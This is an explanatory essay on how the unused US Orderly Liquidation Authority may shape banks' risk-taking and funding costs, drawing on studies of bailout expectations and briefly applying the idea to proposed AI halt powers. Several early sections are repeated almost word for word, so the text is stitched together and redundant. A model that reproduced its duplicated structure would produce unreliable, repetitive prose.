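# How standby resolution powers change firms' behaviour before a crisis: evidence from banks and its bearing on AI halt powers

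## What a standby resolution power is and how it could change behaviour in advance

A standby power is a legal authority that a legislature creates in advance, with set triggers, and that stays unused until an emergency. The United States created one in July 2010 through Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the crisis of 2007–2009. This power, the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), lets the government take control of a large failing financial firm and settle its debts. It is a form of resolution, which means winding down or restructuring a failing financial firm under public authority so that its owners and creditors take the losses. Nobody has ever used the OLA, but it may still have changed how banks behave, because banks' lenders and managers consider what would happen in a failure when they make decisions.

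### Bankruptcy or bailout

On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy, and panic spread through the credit markets. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), a legal history and critique of the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), reports that AIG had almost $1 trillion in assets and more than 76 million customers.

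Nine days after that, Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, failed too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and closes failed banks, sold it to JPMorgan Chase. *Resolving Too-Big-to-Fail Banks in the United States* (Barth and Prabha, 2013) lists it as the largest bank failure in US history and puts the loss to the deposit insurance fund at zero.

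The difference was mostly legal. The FDIC had long had the power to take over an insured bank, usually on a Friday evening, and have it running again by Monday. It had no such power over an investment bank, an insurer or a bank's parent company. If no private buyer came forward for one of these firms, officials could either let it go into bankruptcy, with unknown consequences for its creditors, or rescue it with public money.

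Officials mostly found public money. Within weeks Congress authorized up to $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Zhang reports that roughly $245 billion of that went to banks, including $125 billion to nine of the largest institutions. Most of the rescued firms later repaid the money with interest, but this did little to calm the public. Dodd-Frank's sponsors promised that the next large firm to get into trouble would be allowed to fail.

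### How the Orderly Liquidation Authority works

Bankruptcy is still the first option in law. The OLA is a backup for cases where bankruptcy would seriously damage US financial stability, and Congress drew up no list of firms in advance. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains that officials would consider a specific firm only as it approached default. The FDIC calls the procedure the "three keys" process because three authorities have to agree.

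Two of the requirements for a takeover are written recommendations. Under *Systemic risk determination*, the section of the U.S. Code that governs the decision, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it. If the firm is mainly a securities dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in the FDIC's place. If it is mainly an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office has to approve. The recommendation must explain, among other things, why bankruptcy is not appropriate and how likely a private rescue is.

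The Treasury Secretary gives the final approval. After consulting the President, the Secretary must find that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, that no viable private alternative exists, and that a takeover would avoid or reduce the harm. A firm is "in danger of default" if it is about to enter bankruptcy, if its losses will use up substantially all of its capital and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, if it owes more than it owns, or if it cannot pay its bills. The Secretary must also weigh whether the takeover might encourage creditors and shareholders to take excessive risks, so Congress made advance incentives part of the decision to use the power.

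If the firm's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, which takes control of the firm and pays off claims. If they refuse, the Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington. Under the U.S. Code, the petition is filed under seal, and anyone who recklessly leaks it risks a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. The judge may consider only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" (a lenient test) in finding that the firm is a financial company and that it is in default or close to it. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. The firm can appeal, but no court can pause the takeover in the meantime.

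The FDIC expects to handle the failure of one of the largest banks with a strategy called single point of entry, in which it would take over only the parent company. The subsidiaries, which hold the deposits, make the loans and trade the securities, would pass to a temporary "bridge" company and stay open. Holders of the parent's shares and unsecured bonds would be left with claims on whatever value remains. The FDIC estimates that the process would take nine months or longer, and the law allows three years for a receivership, with limited extensions.

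Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, shareholders receive nothing until every other claimant has been paid, and unsecured creditors bear losses according to their priority. The FDIC must also remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure. The U.S. Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors* lets regulators bar someone from the industry for at least two years if their misconduct brought personal gain, contributed to the failure, and involved dishonesty or persistent disregard for the firm's safety.

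A bridge company needs cash from its first day, and the government can lend it. The FDIC can draw on a Treasury credit line, the Orderly Liquidation Fund, up to a limit that depends on the value of the failed firm's assets. The U.S. Code gives this money priority in repayment. The FDIC describes the fund as a source of temporary liquidity, not a way to absorb losses. If the failed firm's assets do not cover the loan, other financial companies pay the shortfall through a levy, and under the U.S. Code taxpayers "shall bear no losses".

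So far, this procedure is only a plan. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded that people would doubt it until the agency had used it successfully on one of the biggest US banks. Zhang (June 2026) still calls it an untested tool.

### How a power could work without anyone using it

The case for thinking that the OLA matters anyway goes like this:

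1. The power exists.
2. Lenders believe that the government will use it, and so will not rescue them.
3. Lenders therefore charge each bank for the risk that it fails.
4. Managers, who now have to pay for risk, take less of it.

One reason to want a standby resolution power is that expecting a rescue can also change behaviour in advance, in the opposite direction. "Too big to fail" is the expectation that a government will rescue a firm because its failure would do too much damage. The phrase took hold in 1984, when the FDIC put $1 billion into the parent of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest US bank, and Congressman Stewart McKinney complained that the government had created a new class of bank. Each later rescue strengthened the expectation.

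Jeffrey Lacker, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, told a congressional subcommittee that creditors' expectation of a rescue and policymakers' fear of bankruptcy reinforce each other (Lacker, 2013). Creditors who expect a rescue stop paying attention to risk and charge too little interest. Banks respond by borrowing too much, especially through short-term loans that lenders can withdraw within days. Policymakers then fear the damage that the bankruptcy of a giant firm with so much fragile debt would do, so they rescue its creditors, which confirms the creditors' expectation.

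Economists at his bank estimated that explicit guarantees such as deposit insurance, plus implicit ones, covered 57 percent of the financial sector's liabilities at the end of 2011, more than a year after Dodd-Frank. That was up from about 45 percent in 1999. Their least inclusive estimate for 2011 was 37 percent. The two 2011 figures are far apart because investors' expectations of a rescue can't be observed directly, so the economists had to judge what investors could reasonably expect from past rescues.

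What can be observed is the price of a bank's debt, and a simple formula connects the two. Suppose a lender puts $100 into a bank's bonds for a year. There is a 1% chance that the bank becomes insolvent, and if it does, the lender loses 60% of the money. The expected loss is 1% of $60, or 60 cents, so the lender has to charge at least 60 cents more than on a perfectly safe loan just to break even. If the government would step in half the time and make the lender whole, the expected loss is only 30 cents. In general:

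**annual spread = probability of insolvency × share lost × (1 − bailout probability)**

The spread is the extra interest over a safe loan, and bankers quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The bailout probability is the chance, as lenders see it, of a rescue for creditors if the firm becomes insolvent. With a 1% chance of insolvency, a 60% loss and no expected bailout, the spread is 60 basis points. With a 50% bailout probability it is 30. The difference is the bank's funding advantage, the amount by which it borrows more cheaply because lenders expect a rescue. For a bank with $500 billion of such debt, 30 basis points comes to $1.5 billion a year. (These numbers are illustrative, and economists dispute the size of the real advantage.)

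The subsidy also lowers the price of taking additional risk, which is what managers respond to. Suppose this bank's managers are considering a strategy that would double the chance of insolvency, from 1% to 2%. If lenders expect no bailout, the bank's annual interest bill would rise by $3 billion. If they think a bailout is as likely as not, it would rise by only $1.5 billion, which makes the strategy more attractive to managers even though it is just as dangerous.

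Now suppose Congress passes the OLA and lenders cut their estimate of the probability of a bailout from 50% to 20%. The spread rises from 30 to 48 basis points, so the bank pays $900 million more a year for the same debt, which is the third link in the chain. If the fourth link also holds, managers respond by borrowing less or choosing safer assets.

But this makes the effect hard to see. If the managers reduce the chance of insolvency from 1% to 0.625%, the spread falls back to 30 basis points. Someone who looked only at the bank's borrowing costs would conclude that the law had no effect, even though it had worked as its sponsors intended. To infer the bailout probability from a spread, a researcher needs separate estimates of how likely the bank is to fail and how much its creditors would lose. Real spreads also include premiums for bearing risk and for holding bonds that are hard to sell,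 and both premiums jump in a crisis.

The OLA could also influence managers directly, because they face losing their jobs and possibly some of their past pay, whereas in a bailout they may well keep both. Dodd-Frank also makes large banks file living wills, which are plans for how they could fail without wider damage, and regulators can demand changes to a bank if its plan is bad. But the argument that the OLA itself changes behaviour is mainly about creditors, so it depends on what they believe.

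### Why lenders might not believe it

A government that wants to discourage risk should promise never to rescue a bank's creditors. But once a crisis comes, the bank has already taken the risks, and rescuing its creditors may do less harm than keeping the promise. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time the government announces it but no longer best when the government has to carry it out.

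The classic statement of this problem is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it could try to discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees. But people can see that once the houses are up, the government will want to protect them, so they build and get their levees. The announcement fails even though nobody is confused or acting irrationally.

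Banks are like the houses in the earlier example. Suppose a giant bank is failing, and that an ordinary bankruptcy would cost the economy $200 billion while a rescue would cost $50 billion (these figures are also invented). Any official who looks only at the damage still to come will choose the rescue. Lenders can predict this years in advance, so a law that only forbade rescues would not worry them much. They would expect Congress to repeal it during the crisis.

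The OLA improves on a bare promise because it tries to make failure cheaper. If keeping the subsidiaries open lowers the cost of resolution to $40 billion, resolution becomes preferable to a rescue and the threat becomes believable. Congress also made rescues harder to carry out. As Zhang recounts, Dodd-Frank stopped the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single firm outside a broadly available program, and required the Treasury Secretary's approval for any new emergency lending program.

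But $40 billion is an estimate of what an unused procedure would cost. If there is more than a one in sixteen chance that it goes wrong and costs $200 billion after all, the rescue looks cheaper. Zhang makes roughly this argument about why regulators will hesitate: in a panic, with lobbyists calling and millions of jobs at stake, officials use what has worked before. Each time they do, the procedure stays untested, which makes the next official more nervous about using it.

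One reply is that governments face more than one crisis. If a Treasury makes creditors take losses once, they will be more careful afterwards, so the true cost of a rescue is higher than $50 billion. I think this is sound economics but a poor account of how officials decide, because the official in charge faces the consequences of a failed resolution that weekend, while the benefit goes to successors.

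## What a standby resolution power is and how it could change behaviour in advance

A standby power is a legal authority that a legislature creates in advance, with set triggers, for use only in an emergency. The United States created one in July 2010 in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2007–2009 crisis. This power, the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), lets the government take control of a large failing financial firm and settle its debts. It is a form of resolution, which means winding down or restructuring a failing financial firm under public authority so that its owners and creditors take the losses. The government has never used the OLA, but the power may still have changed how banks behave, because banks' lenders and managers consider what would happen in a failure when they make decisions.

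### Bankruptcy or bailout

On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy, and panic spread through the credit markets. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). AIG had almost $1 trillion in assets and more than 76 million customers, according to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), a legal history and critique of the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA).

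Nine days later, Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, also failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits and closes failed banks, arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase. *Resolving Too-Big-to-Fail Banks in the United States* (Barth and Prabha, 2013) lists it as the largest bank failure in the country's history and reports no loss to the deposit insurance fund.

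The contrast arose largely from the law. The FDIC had long had the power to take over an insured bank, usually on a Friday evening, and have it running again by Monday. It had no such power over an investment bank, an insurer or a bank's parent company. If no private buyer came forward for one of these firms, officials could either let it go bankrupt, with unknown consequences for its creditors, or rescue it with public money.

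After Lehman failed, the authorities mostly used public money to rescue other firms. Within weeks, Congress authorized up to $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Roughly $245 billion from the program went to banks, Zhang reports, and nine of the largest institutions got $125 billion. Most of the rescued firms later repaid the money with interest, but this did little to calm the public. Dodd-Frank's sponsors promised that the next giant firm in trouble would be allowed to fail.

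### How the Orderly Liquidation Authority works

Bankruptcy is still the first option in law. The OLA is a backup for cases where bankruptcy would seriously damage the stability of the US financial system. Congress drew up no list of firms in advance, and the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains that officials would consider a specific firm only as it approached default. The FDIC calls the procedure the "three keys" process because three authorities have to agree.

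Before a takeover can go ahead, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it in writing, under the U.S. Code section *Systemic risk determination*. If the firm is mainly a securities dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in the FDIC's place. If it is mainly an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve. The recommendation must explain, among other things, why bankruptcy is not appropriate and how likely a private rescue is.

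The Treasury Secretary must give the final approval. After consulting the President, the Secretary must find that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure under ordinary law would do serious harm to financial stability, that no viable private alternative exists, and that a takeover would avoid or reduce the harm. A firm is in danger of default if it is about to enter bankruptcy, if its losses will use up substantially all of its capital and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, if it owes more than it owns, or if it cannot pay its bills. The Secretary must also weigh whether the takeover might encourage creditors and shareholders to take excessive risks, so Congress included a concern about advance incentives in the conditions for using the power.

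If the firm's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, which takes control of the firm and pays off claims. If they refuse, the Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary files the petition under seal, and anyone who recklessly leaks it risks a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. The judge may consider only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" (a test lenient to the Secretary) in finding that the firm is a financial company and that it is in default or close to it. If the court doesn't rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. The firm can appeal, but no court can pause the takeover in the meantime.

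The FDIC has planned mostly for the failure of a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, a bank on the official list of the largest and most interconnected banks. It expects to use a strategy called single point of entry, in which it would take over only the group's parent company. The subsidiaries, which hold the deposits, make the loans and trade the securities, would pass to a temporary "bridge" company and stay open. The parent's shares and unsecured bonds would remain with the failed parent as claims on whatever value is left. The FDIC estimates that the process would take nine months or longer, and the law allows a receivership three years, with limited extensions.

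The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires that shareholders receive nothing until every other claimant has been paid in full, and that unsecured creditors bear losses according to their priority. The FDIC must also remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure. The U.S. Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors* allows regulators to bar a senior executive or director from the industry for at least two years if that person's misconduct brought personal gain, contributed to the failure, and involved dishonesty or persistent disregard for the firm's safety.

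A bridge company needs cash from its first day, and the government provides it through a Treasury credit line called the Orderly Liquidation Fund. The FDIC can draw on the fund up to a limit that depends on the value of the failed firm's assets. The U.S. Code gives this money priority in repayment. The FDIC describes the fund as a temporary source of liquidity, not a means of absorbing losses. If the firm's assets do not cover the loan, other financial companies pay the shortfall through a levy. Under the U.S. Code, taxpayers "shall bear no losses".

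The procedure is still a plan. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, had conceded that people would doubt it until the agency had used it successfully on a US G-SIB. Zhang (June 2026) calls it an untested tool.

### How a power could work without anyone using it

The case for thinking that the OLA matters anyway goes like this:

1. The power exists.
2. Lenders believe that the government will use it, and so will not rescue them.
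3. Lenders therefore charge each bank for the risk that it fails.
4. Managers, who now have to pay for risk, take less of it.

Standby resolution powers are meant to counter the belief that some firms are "too big to fail", meaning that a government will rescue them because their failure would do too much damage. Barth and Prabha trace this belief to 1984, when the FDIC put $1 billion into the parent of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest US bank. Congressman Stewart McKinney declared that the government had created a new class of bank.

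Jeffrey Lacker, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, described the result to a congressional subcommittee as two beliefs that reinforce each other (Lacker 2013). Creditors who expect a rescue monitor risk less closely and lend too cheaply. Banks respond by borrowing too much, especially through short-term loans that creditors can withdraw within days. Policymakers then fear what the bankruptcy of a giant firm with so much fragile debt would do, so they rescue its creditors, which confirms the creditors' expectation.

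Economists at his bank tried to measure how much borrowing was protected in this way. They estimated that explicit guarantees, such as deposit insurance, and implicit ones together covered 57 percent of the financial sector's liabilities at the end of 2011, more than a year after Dodd-Frank, up from about 45 percent in 1999. Their narrowest estimate for 2011 was 37 percent. The estimates differ this much because the economists were judging what investors could reasonably expect from past rescues, and nobody can observe those expectations directly.

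Researchers can observe the price of a bank's debt, though, and a simple formula connects the two. Suppose a lender puts $100 into a bank's bonds for a year. There is a 1% chance that the bank becomes insolvent, and if it does, the lender loses 60% of the money. The expected loss is 1% of $60, or 60 cents, so the lender has to charge about 60 cents more than on a perfectly safe loan just to break even. If the government would step in half the time and make the lender whole, the expected loss is only 30 cents. In general:

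annual spread = probability of insolvency × share lost × (1 − bailout probability)

The spread is the extra interest over a safe loan, and bankers quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The bailout probability is the chance, as lenders see it, that the government rescues creditors if the firm becomes insolvent. With a 1% chance of insolvency, a 60% loss and no expected bailout, the spread is 60 basis points. With a 50% bailout probability it is 30. The difference is the bank's funding advantage, the amount by which it borrows more cheaply because lenders expect a rescue. For a bank with $500 billion of such debt, 30 basis points comes to $1.5 billion a year. (These numbers are illustrative; economists dispute the size of the real advantage.)

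The expected bailout also lowers the cost of taking additional risk, which is what managers weigh when they make a decision. Suppose this bank's managers are considering a strategy that would double its chance of insolvency, from 1% to 2%. If lenders expect no bailout, the strategy adds $3 billion to the bank's annual interest bill. If they think a bailout is as likely as not, it adds only $1.5 billion, even though the risk of insolvency is the same.

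Now suppose Congress passes the OLA and lenders cut their estimate of the bailout probability from 50% to 20%. The spread rises from 30 to 48 basis points, and the bank pays $900 million more a year for the same debt. Its managers have a reason to borrow less or choose safer assets.

If they do, the effect becomes hard to see. If the chance of insolvency falls from 1% to 0.625%, the spread returns to 30 basis points. Someone who looked only at the bank's borrowing costs would conclude that the law had done nothing, even though it had done what its sponsors wanted. To learn about the bailout probability from a spread, a researcher needs separate estimates of how likely the bank is to fail and how much its creditors would lose. Real spreads also include compensation for bearing risk and for holding bonds that are hard to sell, and both can rise sharply in a crisis.

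The OLA could also influence firms through their managers, who stand to lose their jobs and possibly some of their past pay if it is used, whereas in a bailout they may well keep both. Dodd-Frank also makes large banks file living wills, plans that show how they could fail without wider damage. But the argument that the OLA itself changes behaviour is mainly about creditors, so it depends on what they believe.

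### Why lenders might not believe it

A government that wants to discourage banks from taking risks should promise never to rescue their creditors. Once a crisis comes, the banks have already taken the risks, and breaking the promise may do the least harm. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when the government has to carry it out.

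Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is the classic statement of the problem. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could try to discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees. The announcement fails even though nobody is confused or irrational, because people can see that once the houses are up, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and they get their levees.

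Banks are in much the same position as the homeowners. Suppose a giant bank is failing, and an ordinary bankruptcy would cost the economy $200 billion while a rescue would cost $50 billion. (These figures are also invented.) Any official who looks only at the damage still to come will choose the rescue. Lenders can work this out years in advance, so a law that merely forbade rescues might not worry them much, because they could expect Congress to change it in a crisis.

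The OLA improves on a bare promise by trying to make failure cheaper. If keeping the subsidiaries open brings the cost of a resolution down to $40 billion, resolution becomes a better option than a rescue, and the threat to use it becomes believable. Congress also made rescues harder. As Zhang recounts, Dodd-Frank stopped the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single firm outside a widely available program, and required the Treasury Secretary's approval for any new emergency lending facility.

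But the $40 billion is a guess about how an unused procedure would go. If there is more than a one in sixteen chance that it goes wrong and the bill comes to $200 billion after all, the rescue looks cheaper. This is roughly why Zhang expects regulators to hesitate. In a panic, with firms lobbying for help and millions of jobs at stake, officials use what has worked before. Each time they do, the tool stays untested, and its credibility (how far firms and investors believe that officials will use a power when its trigger is met) drops further.

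The true cost of a rescue seems higher than $50 billion, because governments face more than one crisis, and if the Treasury makes creditors take losses once, they will be more careful afterwards. But the officials deciding would answer for a botched resolution that same weekend, while most of the benefit from a successful one would go to their successors.

V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe's 2016 paper, *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, models an economy in which costly bankruptcies help private contracts work well. A well-meaning government that cannot commit in advance to refusing bailouts will rescue firms to avoid those costs, and the expectation of rescue undermines the contracts. In the model, a power of orderly resolution improves on bailouts, but the government must also limit firms' borrowing and tax them for being large.

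In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole consider many banks at once. Help in a crisis is often hard to target at particular banks. A cut in interest rates, for instance, reaches every borrower, so it is justified only when many banks are in trouble together. Each bank therefore does better to take the same risks as its rivals, because a rescue is more likely if they fail together. This is a problem for the OLA, which deals with firms one at a time. Zhang compares the OLA to putting out a fire in a single house, which helps if only that house is burning but does not save a neighbourhood that is already alight.

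Lacker worried instead about the design of the OLA. The law lets the FDIC treat similar creditors differently and borrow from the Treasury to pay them. Short-term lenders might conclude that they would be favoured and keep lending cheaply, and regulators would then feel forced to pay them to avoid turmoil. He thought the OLA risked making rescues a permanent practice, and he wanted Congress to improve bankruptcy law so that the government could eventually give up the power.

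The FDIC's later planning addresses only part of this. Regulators now require the G-SIBs to carry long-term debt at the parent company that can absorb losses, so there should be creditors who bear them. But under single point of entry the subsidiaries stay open and that debt protects their creditors, so much short-term lending may be about as safe as Lacker's sceptical investors supposed. If the OLA changed any price, it was most likely that of the parent company's long-term bonds.

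### Separating the law from everything else

A rise in the biggest banks' spreads after July 2010 would be only weak evidence that the resolution power had an effect, because the economy, interest rates and bank capital rules were all changing too. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period.

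In an invented example, the largest banks pay a spread of 30 basis points before the law and mid-sized banks pay 70. Afterwards, the largest pay 80 and the mid-sized pay 100. Nobody ever expected a rescue for the mid-sized banks, so the researcher treats their 30-point rise as the effect of whatever hit all banks, and attributes the remaining 20 points of the largest banks' 50-point rise to the law.

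The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. No one can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The assumption is somewhat doubtful for Dodd-Frank because the same act put other new requirements on the largest banks, and the method cannot by itself separate the effect of the OLA from the effects of those requirements.

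It is also hard to say when the period before the law ended. Zhang records that the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, called for a power of this kind in March 2009, and that the administration sent Congress a draft that July, a year before President Obama signed the act. Lenders who saw the law coming could have adjusted their prices in 2009, in which case a comparison around the signing date would miss part of the effect. Firms can also act early, and some of what they do while the law is pending may be the opposite of what it is meant to encourage.

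The same question applies to AI halt powers, which lawmakers have begun to write into bills. A halt power is a standby power to order an AI developer to suspend, restrict or shut down a model or its development. Supporters hope to deter reckless scaling, which means enlarging or deploying AI systems faster than the developer can show is safe. If a government used the power rarely or never, nearly all of its benefit would have to come in advance, from developers and investors who expected a halt and adjusted to avoid one. As with banks, developers might doubt that the government would use the power, because halting a model that many businesses depend on would be costly. Between the proposal and the law, a developer might also hurry to finish whatever the law was going to stop. Banks are an imperfect guide, partly because no bond market puts a price on the chance that a regulator halts a model,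 but they offer more than fifteen years of evidence on how firms behave under a drastic power that nobody has used.

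## The funding costs of large US banks before and after the Orderly Liquidation Authority

The OLA can discourage risk through creditors only if they expect the government to use it, and the best evidence of what they expect is the interest they charge the largest banks. The most recent studies find that creditors consider a rescue less likely than they did before 2008, but still more likely than not. It is much less clear how much of this change the OLA caused, because it was introduced alongside many other reforms, less than two years after the government let Lehman fail.

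### Comparing large firms with small ones

Large financial firms may pay less on their bonds than small ones because investors expect them to be rescued, but also because they are more diversified and their bonds are easier to sell. To separate these explanations, *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) compares the effect of size on borrowing costs in finance with its effect in other industries. A giant manufacturer also enjoys the ordinary benefits of size, but its creditors have less reason to expect a rescue. If size lowers borrowing costs by more in finance than elsewhere, expected bailouts are a plausible explanation for the difference.

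They used unsecured bonds traded in the United States between 1990 and 2012, and counted a financial firm as large if it was in the top tenth by assets that year. They looked at both the level of spreads and how much spreads moved with risk. One of their measures of risk was distance to default, the number of standard deviations by which a firm's assets exceed the level at which it would default. For example, if a bank has assets of $100 billion, would default at $90 billion, and the value of its assets moves by about 5% in a typical year, its distance to default is about two.

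When a mid-sized financial firm became safer by one standard deviation of this measure, its spread fell by 105 basis points. For the largest tenth of financial firms, the same improvement lowered the spread by only 21 basis points. Outside finance, size made little difference, with the spread falling by 56 basis points for mid-sized firms and 49 for the largest. Lenders to the biggest financial firms seem to have paid little attention to whether those firms were becoming safer or riskier, which makes sense if they were counting on government support. An early version of *The End of Market Discipline?* put the average funding advantage at about 28 basis points a year over 1990–2010, with a peak of more than 120 in 2009.

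Acharya and colleagues also ran event studies, which measure how prices move around a particular date. After Lehman collapsed, the spreads of larger financial firms rose more than those of smaller ones and became more sensitive to risk. The opposite happened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns and after the Troubled Asset Relief Program. So the method can detect a big change in bailout expectations.

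The study found no significant change in expectations of support for large firms around Dodd-Frank. It tested two dates: 29 June 2010, when House and Senate negotiators agreed on a final text, and 21 July, when President Obama signed it. The result was the same for windows of ten days and twelve months around these dates.

They then compared different bonds from the same firms. The FDIC had begun to guarantee some new bonds temporarily in October 2008, so many banks had both guaranteed and unguaranteed bonds outstanding. If Dodd-Frank had convinced investors that there would be no more rescues, the explicit guarantee should have become more valuable. Instead its value fell, and the unguaranteed bonds became less sensitive to risk.

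I think this is good evidence that the signing of the law surprised nobody, but weaker evidence that the law had no effect. The administration had sent Congress a draft a year earlier, so prices may already have moved. The explicit guarantee would also have lost value if investors simply thought banks were less likely to fail than during the crisis. In July 2010 nobody knew how the FDIC would wind down a giant bank, because the agency did not publish its single-point-of-entry plan for comment until December 2013.

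Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The End of Market Discipline?* after extending their earlier sample to 2020. Before Dodd-Frank was implemented, they again found that spreads were less sensitive to risk at large financial firms than at smaller ones, but after 2012 they found no difference by size. They consider this consistent with creditors disciplining banks more strictly after the reforms.

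Hett and Schmidt (2017), in *Bank rescues and bailout expectations*, measured bailout expectations using the relationship between firms' credit spreads and share returns. When a bank's prospects worsen, its shares and bonds should both lose value, but the bonds should react less if bondholders expect a rescue. They found that bailout expectations peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's failure and returned to pre-crisis levels once the Dodd-Frank process had begun. On this account, the reforms reversed the effect of the crisis rescues but left creditors no more worried than they had been in 2007.

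*Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, makes the broadest comparison. It used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013, varying how they measured size, credit risk and the ease of selling a bond. Each model compared the bond spreads of two bank holding companies (the parents of banking groups) with the same credit risk, one with $1 trillion in assets and the other with $10 billion. The larger company paid less in all 42 models in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 through 2013, it paid more in over half of the models.

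GAO also reviewed 16 earlier studies, which generally also found that large banks' funding advantage had shrunk. One put the advantage in bond costs at roughly 100 basis points in 2009 and 40 by 2011. The International Monetary Fund, using data from a different market, estimated roughly 100 in 2009 and 15 in 2013.

Part of the apparent decline in the subsidy by 2013 may reflect healthier banks, so it does not show that the subsidy had disappeared. If a bank has almost no chance of failing this year, the subsidy is almost zero even if everyone is certain of a rescue. GAO tested for this by using the models to predict funding costs in 2010–2013 if credit risk had been as high as in the crisis. In that scenario, large companies might still have paid less than small ones.

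This left room for disagreement when the report came out. Americans for Financial Reform (2014), a group that favours stricter regulation, stressed that the advantage had existed in 2006–2011 and would probably return when credit risk rose. Testimony published by American Action Forum, *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014), called attempts to measure the subsidy an "elusive quest" because many other things affect what banks pay to borrow.

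Comparing large firms with small ones also has a more basic problem, because it assumes that nobody expects the small ones to be rescued. Cochrane and Seru (2024) argue that too big to fail is "now enshrined", and that governments rescue small companies and their creditors too. If lenders have come to believe this, the gap in funding costs between large and small firms could close because they expect both to be rescued. To rule that out, we need to know whether creditors of the largest banks now charge more than before for the same risk.

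### Separating bailout beliefs from the risk of failure

Creditors are certainly charging more. A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that insures a lender against a borrower's default, and its annual price is close to the spread on the borrower's bonds. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks, reports that insuring against the default of a US G-SIB cost about 0.25% a year in 2007 and about 1% in 2022. Over roughly the same period, these banks' capital rose from $297 billion to $997 billion. The Forum has an interest in arguing that its members no longer get a subsidy, but it is right that this is odd, because banks with more capital should cost less to insure unless creditors now expect to lose more when one fails.

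*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, *American Economic Review*, 2025) is the most careful attempt to explain it. The economists studied six US G-SIBs: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The study covers 2001 to 2022, according to Australian National University, where two of the three work. They used a structural model, which derives the value of a bank's debt and shares from the value of its assets, and fitted it to the banks' accounts and the market prices of their debt, shares and share options.

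The basic idea is to compare what creditors charged before and after the crisis when the bank was equally close to failure. An earlier presentation, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, starts from the spread formula, which we can rearrange as:

spread ÷ (1 − bailout probability) = probability of insolvency × share lost

The presentation then works roughly as follows:

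1. Estimate the value and volatility of each bank's assets from its accounts and share price. Shareholders own whatever is left after the debts, so their shares carry information about how much is left and how fast it is changing.
2. Use these estimates to calculate the bank's distance to default, which stands in for the probability of insolvency.
3. Compare spreads at the same distance to default in different years, allowing for changes in the extra return that investors demand for holding any company's risky debt.
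4. Attribute what remains of the increase to a lower bailout probability.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a bank with a distance to default of two had a spread of 40 basis points before the crisis and has a spread of 100 now. If the chance of insolvency and the share lost have not changed, creditors must think they are 2.5 times as likely to be left without a rescue.

Steps 1 and 4 depend on each other. A likely bailout makes the bank's debt cheaper, which raises the value of its shares, so the share price already includes part of the subsidy. A likely bailout also leads the owners to keep the bank going for longer before they default. The economists therefore have to solve for the bailout probability and the distance to default together.

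The paper's main finding is that wholesale debt, borrowed from professional investors instead of ordinary depositors, costs these banks about 170% more than before the crisis at the same insolvency risk. According to the American Economic Association's short summary, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), creditors before the crisis saw only about a 5% chance that the government would let them take losses. This rose to around 10% afterwards, and eventually to as much as 20%. The model still implies an average bailout probability of roughly 87%.

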